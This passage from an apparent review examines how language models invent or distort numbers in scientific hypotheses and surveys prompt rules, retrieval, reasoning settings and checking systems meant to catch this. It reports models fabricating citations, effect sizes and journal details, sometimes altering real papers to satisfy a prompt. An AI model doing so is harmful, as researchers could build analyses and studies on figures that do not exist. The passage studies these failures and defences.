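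Under the rules, the two models together marked 88 of the 90 gaps with placeholders, even though the prompt still demanded citations. The rule that placeholders are acceptable probably helped by making clear which instruction takes priority. A user who asks for "a precise, quantitative hypothesis" and adds "do not invent numbers" does not say which takes priority, and deleting "quantitative" would remove the conflict.

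### Words in place of numbers

A model can follow a ban on numbers and still make an unfounded claim about size. "High serum X strongly raises the risk of dementia" contains no digits, so a program that counts unsupported numbers would give it a perfect score. But "strongly" has no more basis than an invented ratio of 1.47, and it is harder to refute because someone might call almost any ratio above 1 strong. "Significantly" is worse, since readers of scientific abstracts will assume that somebody calculated a P value.

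Peters and Chin-Yee found that when the older models summarised a text, their most common change was to drop the quantifier from a statement. A quantifier can be a word such as "many" as well as a percentage, so this finding doesn't show how often effect sizes were lost, but some of their examples do lose the figures. One abstract described "strong detrimental effects" of disinformation on climate beliefs and gave effects between −0.14 and −0.33. ChatGPT-4's summary said that disinformation "significantly undermines" those beliefs and left the figures out. If these are standardised differences, as the symbol in the abstract suggests, they are fairly small by the usual conventions, so the summary omitted the information a reader would need to question the word "strong".

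In another example, the original conclusion specified two weekly doses of a diabetes drug and a period of 26 weeks, and reported that body mass index did not change. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The models were not told to avoid numbers in any of these summaries, so the examples show a general tendency of the models, not an effect of such an instruction.

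Instructions can restrain this sort of language. In Jha and colleagues' revision test, the rules eliminated added superlatives, even though the printed version of the rules doesn't mention superlatives. However, the paragraphs in that test already contained supported numbers. A hypothesis about serum X has no effect size to cite, and a model may be more inclined to use an adverb instead. A test of whether a ban works should count words about size as well as numbers.

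### Older and newer models

Developers have since replaced every model in these experiments with newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were already old when Peters and Chin-Yee published their results, and gpt-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now well behind current models. Even gpt-5.2, the most recent model that Jha and colleagues tested, has successors.

Comparisons between model generations suggest that newer models do not reliably invent less by default but respond better to clear instructions. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test of false medical details on GPT-5. According to a summary by the website OwnYourAI, GPT-5 went along with the false detail in 65% of cases by default and about 8% with the warning. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 53% and 23%. In *Paper Pilot*, gpt-5.2 invented more citations than gpt-4o-mini with the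 ordinary prompt but fewer missing results. It also followed the rules more closely in every test.

All four of these models come from OpenAI, and the instructions they received were specific. The vaguer request in Peters and Chin-Yee's study had its worst effect on DeepSeek, one of the newer models they tested. A current model will probably follow a well-designed rule about numbers better than the published figures suggest, but there is less reason to expect that telling it to "be accurate" will help.

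### Four wordings for serum X

The table compares four instructions a user might add to a request for a hypothesis about serum X and dementia. The results are predictions based on the experiments above, since nobody has tested these wordings on generated hypotheses.

| Instruction | Likely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Be accurate and do not introduce errors." | "High serum X raises dementia risk, HR 1.47 (95% CI 1.21 to 1.79)" | There is no source for the model to be accurate about |
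| "Do not give numbers you cannot verify." | "High serum X is strongly associated with dementia" | "Verify" is vague, and words can replace the number |
| "Give a result only if a source in this conversation contains it. Otherwise write [TBD: evidence needed]." | "High serum X is associated with a higher rate of dementia, HR [TBD: needs a cohort study]" | It excludes useful forecasts, and some models may give way if the user objects |
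| "State the direction only, with no words about size. On a separate line, give a forecast range labelled as your own estimate and name the comparable effects behind it, or write 'no basis for a forecast'." | "People with high serum X develop dementia at a higher rate. No basis for a forecast." | It is long, and the model may name comparisons that don't justify the range |

The request for accuracy is the least promising. It might make the model more cautious about published trials, but it doesn't specify that an estimate for serum X would be an error. The plain ban is better because it at least identifies numbers as the problem. Its effect probably depends on the rest of the prompt, and a model that follows the ban may also drop legitimate design thresholds.

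The placeholder instruction has the best experimental support because it resembles the rules that Jha and colleagues tested. It suits a user who has supplied papers or data, and the next step for that user is to check the output against them. It is less suitable for a user who wants the model's own forecast, because the sources cannot contain that forecast.

The instruction with a separate forecast line allows that, and it gives the model an acceptable reply when it has no basis for a forecast. Zou and Liu's work on priors offers some support, since Claude Opus 4.7 in effect answered "unknown" when they hid the variables' names. The separate line also makes it easier to notice if a later edit removes the label. With either of the last two instructions, the user should add that the model may propose thresholds for the study's design if it labels them as choices. The user should also delete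 any request for a precise or quantitative prediction from the rest of the prompt.

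## Controlled experiments: supplying sources and checking outputs

An instruction relies on the model to identify which numbers have a basis. A user can also put evidence in the prompt, change the model's settings, or run a program that checks the numbers afterwards. These measures work best when the right number already exists, and there is none for the hazard ratio of serum X.

### Putting the reference text in the prompt

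The clearest experiment on supplied evidence comes from a hospital pharmacy. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared pharmacists working with and without a language model, Qwen3-14B, which is fairly small and open. It also tested the model alone by asking it twice to find problems in the same 213 prescriptions. In one run, the model relied on its training. In the other, software looked up each drug's code and pasted the matching parts of its package insert (the official text on doses, uses and interactions) into the prompt.

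Senior pharmacists counted a hallucination whenever the model contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance. The number of prescriptions with a hallucination fell from 42 (19.7%) without the inserts to 10 (4.7%) with them. Thirty-three prescriptions had one only without the inserts, one only with them, and nine in both runs.

With the inserts, errors about doses and approved uses fell from 26 to 2, but errors about drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8. The model can usually find a dose in a single insert, but it may have to combine several to identify an interaction. Most of the remaining interaction errors involved prescriptions for more than two drugs, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model still extrapolated when the inserts overlapped. Writing a new hypothesis also involves combining sources, so it is more like identifying interactions than looking up doses.

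The test conditions were favourable because the database covered every drug in the sample, and the inserts were both the supplied evidence and the main standard for judging the answers. The relative reduction of 76% is close to the 73% that Jha and colleagues' rules achieved with gpt-4o-mini, but the tasks differ too much to show which measure works better.

### When the sources cannot contain the answer

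Supplied evidence helped less when models had to predict something new. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the models could reason about the answer from the supplied material but could not look it up.

| Material supplied | GPT-4o, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 43.2% |
| Papers | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Database of known relations | 62.2% | 43.7% |
| Both | 67.0% | 39.6% |

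GPT-4o improved noticeably only when given both kinds of material, and the small Llama model did worse with both than with neither. A current model would probably use the papers better, but papers about other markers don't contain a hazard ratio for serum X.

### A real number for the wrong population

Retrieval can also supply a real number that doesn't apply. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. Of the 153 classifiable wrong answers that models gave without a source, 66% were superseded Australian rules, 22% were rules from other countries, and 12% were values that appear in no rule. With web search, the models answered 84% to 95% of questions correctly, even though some questions were designed so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign.

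*MetaRigor* (2026), on automated meta-analysis, describes a similar problem within a single paper. The SELECT2 trial compared medical therapy alone with medical therapy plus surgical removal of a blood clot, and its report gives deaths at two time points.

| Outcome | Clot removal | Medical therapy alone | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) | 0.93 |
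| Death within 90 days | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) | 0.93 |

If a model reports the hospital deaths as 90-day deaths, the ratio hardly changes, so a reader has no reason to suspect a mistake. But a team that used those figures to plan a 90-day study would expect far too few deaths and recruit more patients than it needed.

### Reasoning and other settings

Many models have a reasoning setting, which lets them work through a problem before answering. *Configuration over Content* (Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz, 2026) is an audit for the November 2026 European conference of the health economics society ISPOR. Campbell and colleagues asked one commercial model for reviews of how common diabetes is. The model fabricated 1 of 71 references with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it fabricated 21 of 54, and web search did not reduce the problem. The free version fabricated 5 of 27.

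The difference is large, but the audit covered only 152 references, from three versions of one question under five configurations. References within a review are not independent, so one bad review could account for many of the 21. The researchers work for a company that sells software for reviewing evidence, and they recommend such tools.

A much larger test found a smaller effect. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, without web search. They could verify 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. Low effort still involves some reasoning, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The choice of model can matter more than either setting. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable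 across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model.

Reasoning can even make matters worse if the prompt demands something the model doesn't have. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked two models for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, although the best-known papers in that field often appear at conferences. The prompt required a volume, an issue and page numbers for every entry and gave no option to answer "I don't know".

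| Share of 250 entries | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 75% | 13% | 66% | 26% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 5% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| No such paper | 8% | 11% | 6% | 12% |

With reasoning, the models followed the request more often, partly by changing the facts. One entry listed a well-known conference paper as an article in an engineering journal, with an invented volume and page range. Fully accurate entries rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The rise in entirely fabricated papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

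Niimi recommends giving models an acceptable alternative to inventing an answer, such as saying that they don't know. Campbell and colleagues' model had such an alternative because it could choose how many references to include. If a prompt requires a hazard ratio for serum X, a reasoning model might give a real ratio that belongs to another marker. None of these tests counted invented effect sizes. In Hobor and colleagues' work, more reasoning did not consistently improve the ranges that models gave for population statistics.

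### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A program can check numbers after the model has written them. Solatorio's system, Proof-Carrying Numbers, does so in four steps:

1. The application retrieves records from a database. Each record has an identifier, a value and a unit, and states what the value measures, where and when.
2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag that contains the identifier of a record.
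3. A program finds that record and compares the two values under a declared rule, such as an exact match or a match after rounding.
4. The display marks the number as verified if the values match and shows a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

In a demonstration, a model gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69%. The stored value was 5.69201612823412, so the number failed a rule requiring an exact match, and the display showed a warning. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimals would have accepted it. The display adds the verification mark itself, so a model can't make a number look verified by typing a tick beside it.

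Solatorio proves that a number can receive the mark only if it matches a record. But the proof doesn't ensure that the model tags its numbers, and the paper doesn't measure how often models do. The system also doesn't yet handle calculated values, so the ovarian cancer hazard ratio of 1.51 would go unmarked even if all four figures behind it were verified.

The matching rule has another gap because it compares values and ignores the surrounding words. If a model put the Philippine figure and its tag in a sentence about Vietnam, the number would still pass. A reader could catch the mistake by opening the record's details in the display.

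### Requiring evidence for each hypothesis

*Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (Park, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to hypotheses. The team photographed human retinal cells exposed to five dose rates of radiation over nine weeks and asked a Gemini model what was happening inside the cells. Each of the 45 prompts covered one week and one dose rate, and included the measured changes in the cells' appearance, similar cases from a reference library, and extracts from papers, all with identifiers.

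Every hypothesis had to follow a schema, a fixed set of fields that a program can check. The schema required at least one measured observation and at least one retrieved item. If a hypothesis lacked either or cited an identifier that was not in the prompt, the program rejected the output and asked the model to try again, up to three times.

The audit found no invalid references in the 136 hypotheses, but this was almost guaranteed because the program had already rejected any output with an invalid reference. The result shows that the model could satisfy the schema, but not how often it would have cited invalid items without the schema. Park and colleagues also state that the check does not test whether a cited item supports the hypothesis.

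They therefore added a second test. For each biological process, they listed the visible features it should affect, then calculated what share of the most changed features were on the list. The best score rose from 0.24 at the lowest dose rate to 0.89 at the highest, which they interpret as better agreement when the radiation has a stronger effect.

The lists may explain much of that rise. The list for senescence, a state in which cells stop dividing, includes eight of the nine basic features, so that label scores close to 0.9 almost regardless of what the cells do. "Metabolic reprogramming", a common label at low doses, has only two features on its list and can't score much above 0.25 when eight or nine features are compared. In the paper's worked example, the score also counts a fall in image contrast as support for senescence, although the change expected on the list is a rise. The scores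 are therefore weak evidence that the hypotheses fit the measurements.

### Correct numbers in unsupported claims

A model can pass a number check while citing the wrong evidence. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) asked models to explain credit card recommendations from a complete set of data and to cite evidence for each claim. A program checked that the evidence existed, that the names and numbers appeared in the data, and that the evidence was the right type for the claim. For example, a claim that one card beats another had to cite a comparison.

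After one round of corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one number error in 150 explanations. But 841 of its claims, about 46%, cited the wrong type of evidence. The rule on evidence types was strict, so many of those claims may still have been true. The number check was also strict, and rejected 2400.0 because the data had 2400.00. The program checked only what the model declared, so it missed any number that appeared in the text but not in the declaration.

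In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, Boulanger (2026) tested automatic checks on 180 model-written summaries about heart patients in intensive care. The checks rejected seven summaries, all wrongly. Three failed because they mentioned the next "12 h", the period the risk score covers, and that number was missing from the permitted list. Four failed because a filter for demographic terms flagged "white" in "white blood cell count".

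A software fault also labelled every change in a laboratory value as "rising", even when the value had fallen. The number check could not detect this error because it compared only numbers. A checker for hypotheses could make similar mistakes. It might wrongly reject a smallest effect of interest of 1.20 because no source contains it, or accept a real hazard ratio of 0.80 that is wrongly described as a higher risk.

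A second check of a different kind can help. Of the 52 numbers that both Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rule-based checker and a language model accepted, 51 were traceable.

### Matching the measure to the number

The five roles of a number need different checks, because only a reported finding should already be in a source.

| Role | Most suitable measure | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
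| Reported finding | Supply the study, require an identifier, and compare the values by program | Whether the population, outcome and follow-up match the hypothesis |
| Calculated value | Supply the data, ask the model for code, and run the code again | Whether the analysis answers the question |
| Forecast | Supply results for comparable effects, require a label and a range, and score the range later | Whether the comparisons are close enough |
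| Design assumption | Require a reason, with an identifier for any published figure it uses | Whether the effect is realistic or large enough to matter |
| Decision threshold | Require a reason and record the threshold before the analysis | Whether the costs of each kind of error justify it |

A schema could combine these measures by requiring the model to declare a role for every number. The program would reject "HR 1.47 (95% CI 1.21 to 1.79)" as a reported finding for serum X, because the model could not link it to a record. It would accept a range of 1.1 to 1.8 as a forecast if the model named the comparable markers behind it. None of these experiments tested such a schema. The program might accept an invented finding if the model relabelled it as a forecast. The estimate would be no better, but it would no longer be presented as a measurement.

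## Tests of whole hypotheses against data

Showing whether a hypothesis is true takes data, even if a program has confirmed that its numbers match their sources. Researchers have tested model-written hypotheses against gene measurements, brain scans, health records and cell cultures. Unlike the bulk comparisons of predicted and real effect sizes, these tests mostly show whether a relationship exists and in which direction, so a hypothesis can pass even if its number is badly wrong.

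### Three hypotheses from KOSMOS

In *When AI Does Science*, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat audited three hypotheses that KOSMOS had drawn from public data on radiation and gene activity. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the result with a null model, which simulates the results that chance or generic signals would give. For the null models, they ran the same calculation on thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes. The empirical P value is the share of random choices that did at least as well as KOSMOS's.

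| Claim | Data | Result | Random comparison | Empirical P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 10,000 sets of five genes | 0.756 |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 10,000 genes | 0.341 |
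| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | The same 16 | Correlation 0.70 | 10,000 genes | 0.0039 |
| The average activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 5,000 sets of 12 genes | 0.0166 |
| As above | The same 248 | Hazard ratio 2.46 | The same 5,000 | 0.374 |

The auditors treat OGT and CDO1 as parts of one hypothesis. They conclude that KOSMOS made one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one plausible but uncertain discovery (the 12 genes) and one false discovery (DNA repair and p53).

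Calling the p53 claim "false" is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of those (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. The random gene sets produced almost exactly the same share. Even a perfect correlation, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 rankings (8%), so four cell lines could not have supported the claim at the usual 5% level.

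The CDO1 result is promising, but the auditors acknowledge that they tested it on the data KOSMOS had already analysed. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 did at least as well as CDO1. If KOSMOS had searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would have found one of 0.70 by luck alone. The auditors suggest that KOSMOS also drew on the literature, which would make luck a less likely explanation. Testing CDO1 on a new set of cell lines would show whether the correlation was luck.

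### A significant hazard ratio that random genes could match

Each patient's score is the average activity of the 12 genes in the signature. The hazard ratio of 2.46 means the cancer returned at about two and a half times the rate for each extra unit of score. The Wald test, the standard check of whether a hazard ratio differs from 1, gave a P value of 0.007. Those two figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.28 to 4.72. Most readers would take this as good evidence for the signature.

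Random 12-gene signatures had hazard ratios at least as far from 1 as that of KOSMOS's signature 37% of the time. The Wald test checks only whether the signature is related to the hazard, while the random signatures show how well any 12 genes would do. Many genes become more active when tumour cells multiply, so a random handful often helps predict how the disease will progress. The data may well contain a real signal, but the hazard ratio gives no reason to think that KOSMOS's 12 genes are more predictive than random ones.

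The concordance index is more favourable. In 61% of comparable pairs of patients, the one with the higher score relapsed first. Fewer than 2% of random signatures performed as well.

Differences in units may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two signatures predict relapse equally well, so that a rise of one standard deviation in either score multiplies the relapse rate by 1.43. If one score has a standard deviation of 0.4 units and the other 0.2, their hazard ratios per unit are about 2.5 and 6, respectively. The auditors do not mention putting the scores on a common scale, so some random signatures may have matched 2.46 only because their scores varied little. The 37% therefore casts more doubt on the hazard ratio as a measure than on the genes.

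Anyone with the data can reproduce the calculation that gives 2.46, and the number would pass every provenance check described earlier. It still doesn't support the conclusion that a reader would naturally draw from it.

### Hundreds of hypotheses and later patients

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested hundreds using GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than most in this field of research. They trained eight statistical models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using patients who had joined a large trial by March 1995. GPT-6 Astra queried these models and listed any relationships in them that were unexpected given medical knowledge. Liu and Yang then looked for each relationship in patients who joined later. They counted a relationship as holding if it had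 the stated direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the earlier patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Automatic regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Random pairs of variables | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. In that column, the model and the scan were about equal. Once duplicates were merged, only three of the model's surviving relationships were missing from the scan's list. All 17 well-established relationships in the comparison held, so the later data were good enough to detect real effects of that kind.

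GPT-6 Astra also gave a probability that each relationship would hold. These probabilities had a Brier score of 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time. Checking a proposal against existing data was a much better filter than asking the model how confident it was.

### When a hypothesis counts as supported

A test needs a rule for turning its result into a verdict. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that plans a study, measures organs or tumours in MRI scans, and writes and runs the statistical code. The agents then answer yes, no or inconclusive. A fixed formula separately labels the evidence, and the agents never see the label.

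| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | P below 0.05, with the effect in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | P below 0.05 in the opposite direction, or P of 0.05 or more in a study with at least 80% power |
| Underpowered | P of 0.05 or more in a study with less than 80% power |
| Invalid | The data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

Power here means the chance of detecting the smallest effect size of interest. The "underpowered" label prevents the common mistake of treating a nonsignificant result from a low-power test as evidence against the hypothesis. In one comparison of 13 brain tumour patients with 86 others, the power was 38%, so a nonsignificant result was almost no evidence against the hypothesis.

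Stoffl and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 64 hypotheses about two public collections of heart and brain scans. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose null hypotheses, so a benchmark has to supply claims that should fail. Of the 64 hypotheses, 37 were true, 16 were false or described no effect, and 11 were ones the data could not settle. Five of those 11 were untestable and did not count towards the main score.

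VERITAS, running mainly on GPT-5.2, tested each hypothesis ten times. Its majority verdict was correct for 48 of the remaining 59 hypotheses (81.4%), and the evidence label was correct for 45 (76.3%). Both scores exclude runs that produced no usable output. When Stoffl and colleagues counted unfinished runs as errors, verdict accuracy across individual runs fell from 81.0% to 75.6%.

A model can reach the right verdict on a hypothesis without testing it soundly. On the five hardest hypotheses, models working alone instead of in a team reached the right verdict up to 92% of the time, but never produced statistics that supported the right label. Many of the hypotheses are textbook facts that a model can recall from memory, such as that enlarged, failing hearts pump more weakly.

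The "supported" label does not depend on the size of the effect. When Stoffl and colleagues raised the smallest effect of interest from 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations, the number of supported hypotheses stayed at 32, while "refuted" rose from 14 to 23 and "underpowered" fell from 13 to 4. In one example, VERITAS tested whether a chemical change to the gene MGMT is associated with longer survival in brain cancer. It found a hazard ratio for death of 0.71 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.95) and labelled the hypothesis supported. The label would have been the same if a model had predicted a ratio of 0.50, which is outside that interval.

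The rule also ignores other explanations for an effect. Two groups of patients can differ only because different hospitals scanned them. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built 150 brain-imaging claims with deliberate flaws of this sort and compared several ways of deciding what to report. Panels of model judges, a plain significance test and an adapted version of the VERITAS rule accepted between 23% and 38% of the flawed claims. The paper's own method, also called CONFIRM, accepted at most 3%. It fixes the analysis plan in advance and can then require a result to pass up to five checks, which cover the number of tests tried, differences between sites or scanners, power, alternative analyses and replication.

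Wei and colleagues designed the flaws to match the checks, so the low figure was expected. The comparison is more useful as a test of the other methods, which accepted 79% to 100% of the claims with mismatched scanning sites. The model judges did so even though they were given the evidence of the mismatch.

CONFIRM also handles missing effect sizes sensibly. None of the benchmark claims had a reference effect established in the literature, so the power check used a default Cohen's d of 0.3 for all of them. With a default of 0.1, the strictest version accepted 14% of literature-supported claims instead of 41%. The default is arbitrary, but CONFIRM presents it openly as a design assumption rather than a finding.

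### Sequential falsification

An agent that can run as many tests as it likes will eventually get a small P value by luck. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, address this problem with a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. It works in five steps:

1. An agent works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is false. If serum X had no relation to dementia, for example, its average level should be the same in people who later develop dementia and people who don't.
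2. A model checks that this consequence really follows, and rejects the test if it doesn't.
3. Another agent chooses and runs a statistical test, which gives a P value.
4. The system converts the P value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when there is no effect, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. It declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. Otherwise it tries another test, up to a fixed limit.

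The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 0.5/√p. A P value of 1 then gives 0.5, which halves the evidence so far, and a P value of 0.0088 gives 5.3. With α at 10%, the product has to reach 10. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that it ever gets there is at most 10%, however many tests the agent runs, because each failure shrinks the product and a lucky success has to make up for it.

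In the example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune signal. The first test gave a P value of 1 and the second 0.0088, and their e-values multiply to 2.67. The third test produced no P value. The fourth gave 0.00047, or an e-value of 23. The paper reports a final product of 30.78, but multiplying the three e-values gives about 61, so the system seems to have given the missing test an e-value of 0.5, the same as for the first test. Both products are well above 10.

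Huang and colleagues measured false alarms by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, POPPER wrongly validated 8% to 10% of hypotheses across three benchmarks, close to the intended limit, and it validated 58% to 64% of true hypotheses. Fisher's method, a traditional way to combine P values, had a false alarm rate of 17% to 31%. Nine human specialists performed about as well as POPPER on one of the benchmarks but took nearly ten times as long.

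The mathematical guarantee holds only if each test follows from the hypothesis and each P value is valid. Without the check in the second step, false alarms rose to 30% or more on two benchmarks. A language model does this check, and it passed 85% of proposed tests, while human raters passed 77%. In the paper's analysis of failures, the most common cause was a misread P value (36%), and hallucination accounted for less than 1%.

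### Earlier tests of drug suggestions

The best-known early tests used GPT-4 to suggest new uses for existing drugs. In *Leveraging generative AI to prioritize drug repurposing candidates for Alzheimer’s disease*, Yan, Grabowska and colleagues (2024) asked the model ten times for the 20 most promising drugs. They took the ten it named most often and looked for them in two large collections of US health records. For each drug, they compared the rate of Alzheimer's disease after age 65 in people who had taken it with the rate in similar people who had not.

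Two of the drugs had too few cases to test. Of the other eight, three were associated with a lower risk when Yan and colleagues combined the two sets of records.

| Drug | Hazard ratio (95% CI) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.81) | 0.00006 |
| Losartan | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95) | 0.017 |
| Simvastatin | 0.84 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.024 |

GPT-4 named the drugs, and all the hazard ratios came from patient records. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rank the drugs by potential effectiveness, and it replied several times that the data did not allow a ranking. The results are weaker than "three out of eight" sounds. Only metformin's result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight drugs, and losartan was associated with lower risk in one collection and higher risk in the other. The study also had no null model, such as a set of common drugs that GPT-4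 had not named.

GPT-4 most often named drugs that researchers had already discussed widely. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* points out that how often a model names a drug is not a calibrated probability that the drug works. Li and Gozes (2026), in *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*, searched up to July 2026 and found no repurposed drug nominated by computer that had proved effective in a late-stage Alzheimer's trial. A trial of metformin in people with mild memory problems was still running.

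Li and Gozes also discuss semaglutide, a diabetes drug. Several large sets of health records linked it, or drugs of its type, to less dementia, but in two trials with 3,808 participants who already had early Alzheimer's, it did not slow the disease. The records concerned new diagnoses, so the drug might still prevent Alzheimer's. Even a hazard ratio from millions of real patients may not apply to the claim a team wants to make.

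Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that might kill breast cancer cells while sparing normal ones. They tested 12 pairs in the laboratory, none of which they could find in the cancer literature. They gave each pair a synergy score, which measures how much better the pair works than the stronger of its two drugs alone. Three pairs scored 4.83, 3.29 and 2.49, higher than both positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs.

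The controls were easy to beat, because they scored only 1.02 and −2.59, and GPT-4 had chosen them. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues retested two of the three pairs that had beaten the controls. One rose from 3.29 to 4.75 and the other fell from 2.49 to 1.10. They then gave GPT-4 the first results and asked for more pairs, and three of the four new ones had positive scores.

GPT-4 gave a biological reason for each pair but didn't predict a score, so the experiment tested 12 hypotheses without testing any numerical predictions. A newer laboratory check in *Hakken* (2026) didn't test any either. Specialists picked three hypotheses about genes from more than 1.5 million that a system had generated, and experiments supported two. Because people selected the three so heavily, this result is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

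### Testing the hypothesis and testing its number

A test of a hypothesis that includes a number should check the number separately from the idea, but often it doesn't. In Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues' *Kosmos* (2025), the report that introduced KOSMOS, evaluators tried to reproduce the system's claims with their own analyses. They were told that exact numbers did not have to match as long as the analysis addressed the central idea. This rule is reasonable for judging an idea, but a claim marked "supported" under it may still contain a wrong number.

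Suppose a model states that high serum X raises the rate of dementia with a hazard ratio of 1.47. A cohort study then finds 1.12, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.28. On the log scale, the standard error is

SE = (ln 1.28 − ln 0.98) / 3.92 ≈ 0.068

The distance from the stated number to the observed one is

(ln 1.47 − ln 1.12) / 0.068 ≈ 4.0 standard errors

and the distance from no effect to the observed number is

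(ln 1.12 − ln 1) / 0.068 ≈ 1.7 standard errors

If the true ratio were 1.47, fewer than one in 10,000 studies would find a result this far from it, so the number is wrong, at least for this population. The hypothesis remains unsettled. If serum X had no effect, about one study in ten would find a result this far from 1, so no effect is still possible, as is a modest increase.

POPPER's conversion gives an e-value of about 60 against a ratio of 1.47, but only about 1.6 against there being no effect.

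Other results would lead to other combinations:

| Observed hazard ratio (95% CI) | Do people with high serum X have a higher rate? | Is 1.47 compatible with the data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 (1.25 to 1.68) | Yes | Yes |
| 1.12 (1.03 to 1.22) | Yes | No |
| 1.12 (0.98 to 1.28) | Unsettled | No |
| 1.20 (0.80 to 1.80) | Unsettled | Yes |

If the result were 1.12 (1.03 to 1.22), VERITAS would label the hypothesis supported and POPPER would count the result in its favour. Someone who then cited "the supported hypothesis that serum X raises dementia risk by 47%" would overstate the effect roughly fourfold. If the result were 1.20 (0.80 to 1.80), the study would be too small to establish much about whether serum X raises the risk or by how much. The interval would include 1.47, but that would be little evidence that the model's number was right.

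### How an invented number does harm

An invented confidence interval can distort the evidence directly. Suppose a reviewer mistakes the invented "1.47 (1.21 to 1.79)" for a published result and pools it with the real study's 1.12 (0.98 to 1.28), weighting each by its precision in the usual way. The pooled ratio is 1.22, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.36. The real study was inconclusive, but the pooled result is clearly significant because the invented interval adds the weight of about 400 dementia cases that never occurred.

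The number can also do harm before anyone collects data. For two groups of equal size, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, a study needs

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. This formula gives the case counts mentioned earlier, about 212 for a hazard ratio of 1.47 and 945 for 1.20. If one participant in ten develops dementia, a study would need to recruit about 2,100 people to detect the larger ratio and about 9,500 to detect the smaller one.

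Suppose a team plans for a ratio of 1.47 and stops at 212 cases. The standard error of the log ratio will be 2/√212, or about 0.137. If the true ratio is 1.20, its logarithm is only 1.33 standard errors above zero. The estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero to count as significant, so the team has about a 26% chance of a significant result.

| True hazard ratio | Cases needed for 80% power | Power with 212 cases |
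|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 212 | 80% |
| 1.30 | 457 | 48% |
| 1.20 | 945 | 26% |
| 1.12 | 2,445 | 13% |

If the true ratio is 1.20, the result will most likely not be significant, and its label will depend on which number the team treats as the smallest effect of interest. A study with 212 cases has 80% power to detect a ratio of 1.47, so under the VERITAS rule, a team that chose 1.47 as its smallest effect of interest would have to call the hypothesis refuted. If the team chose 1.20 instead, the same data would count as underpowered.

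A significant result would be more misleading. With 212 cases, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.31, so every significant estimate overstates a true ratio of 1.20. These estimates would average about 1.42. Roughly one team in four would therefore publish a ratio close to the invented 1.47, which would then appear to be correct.

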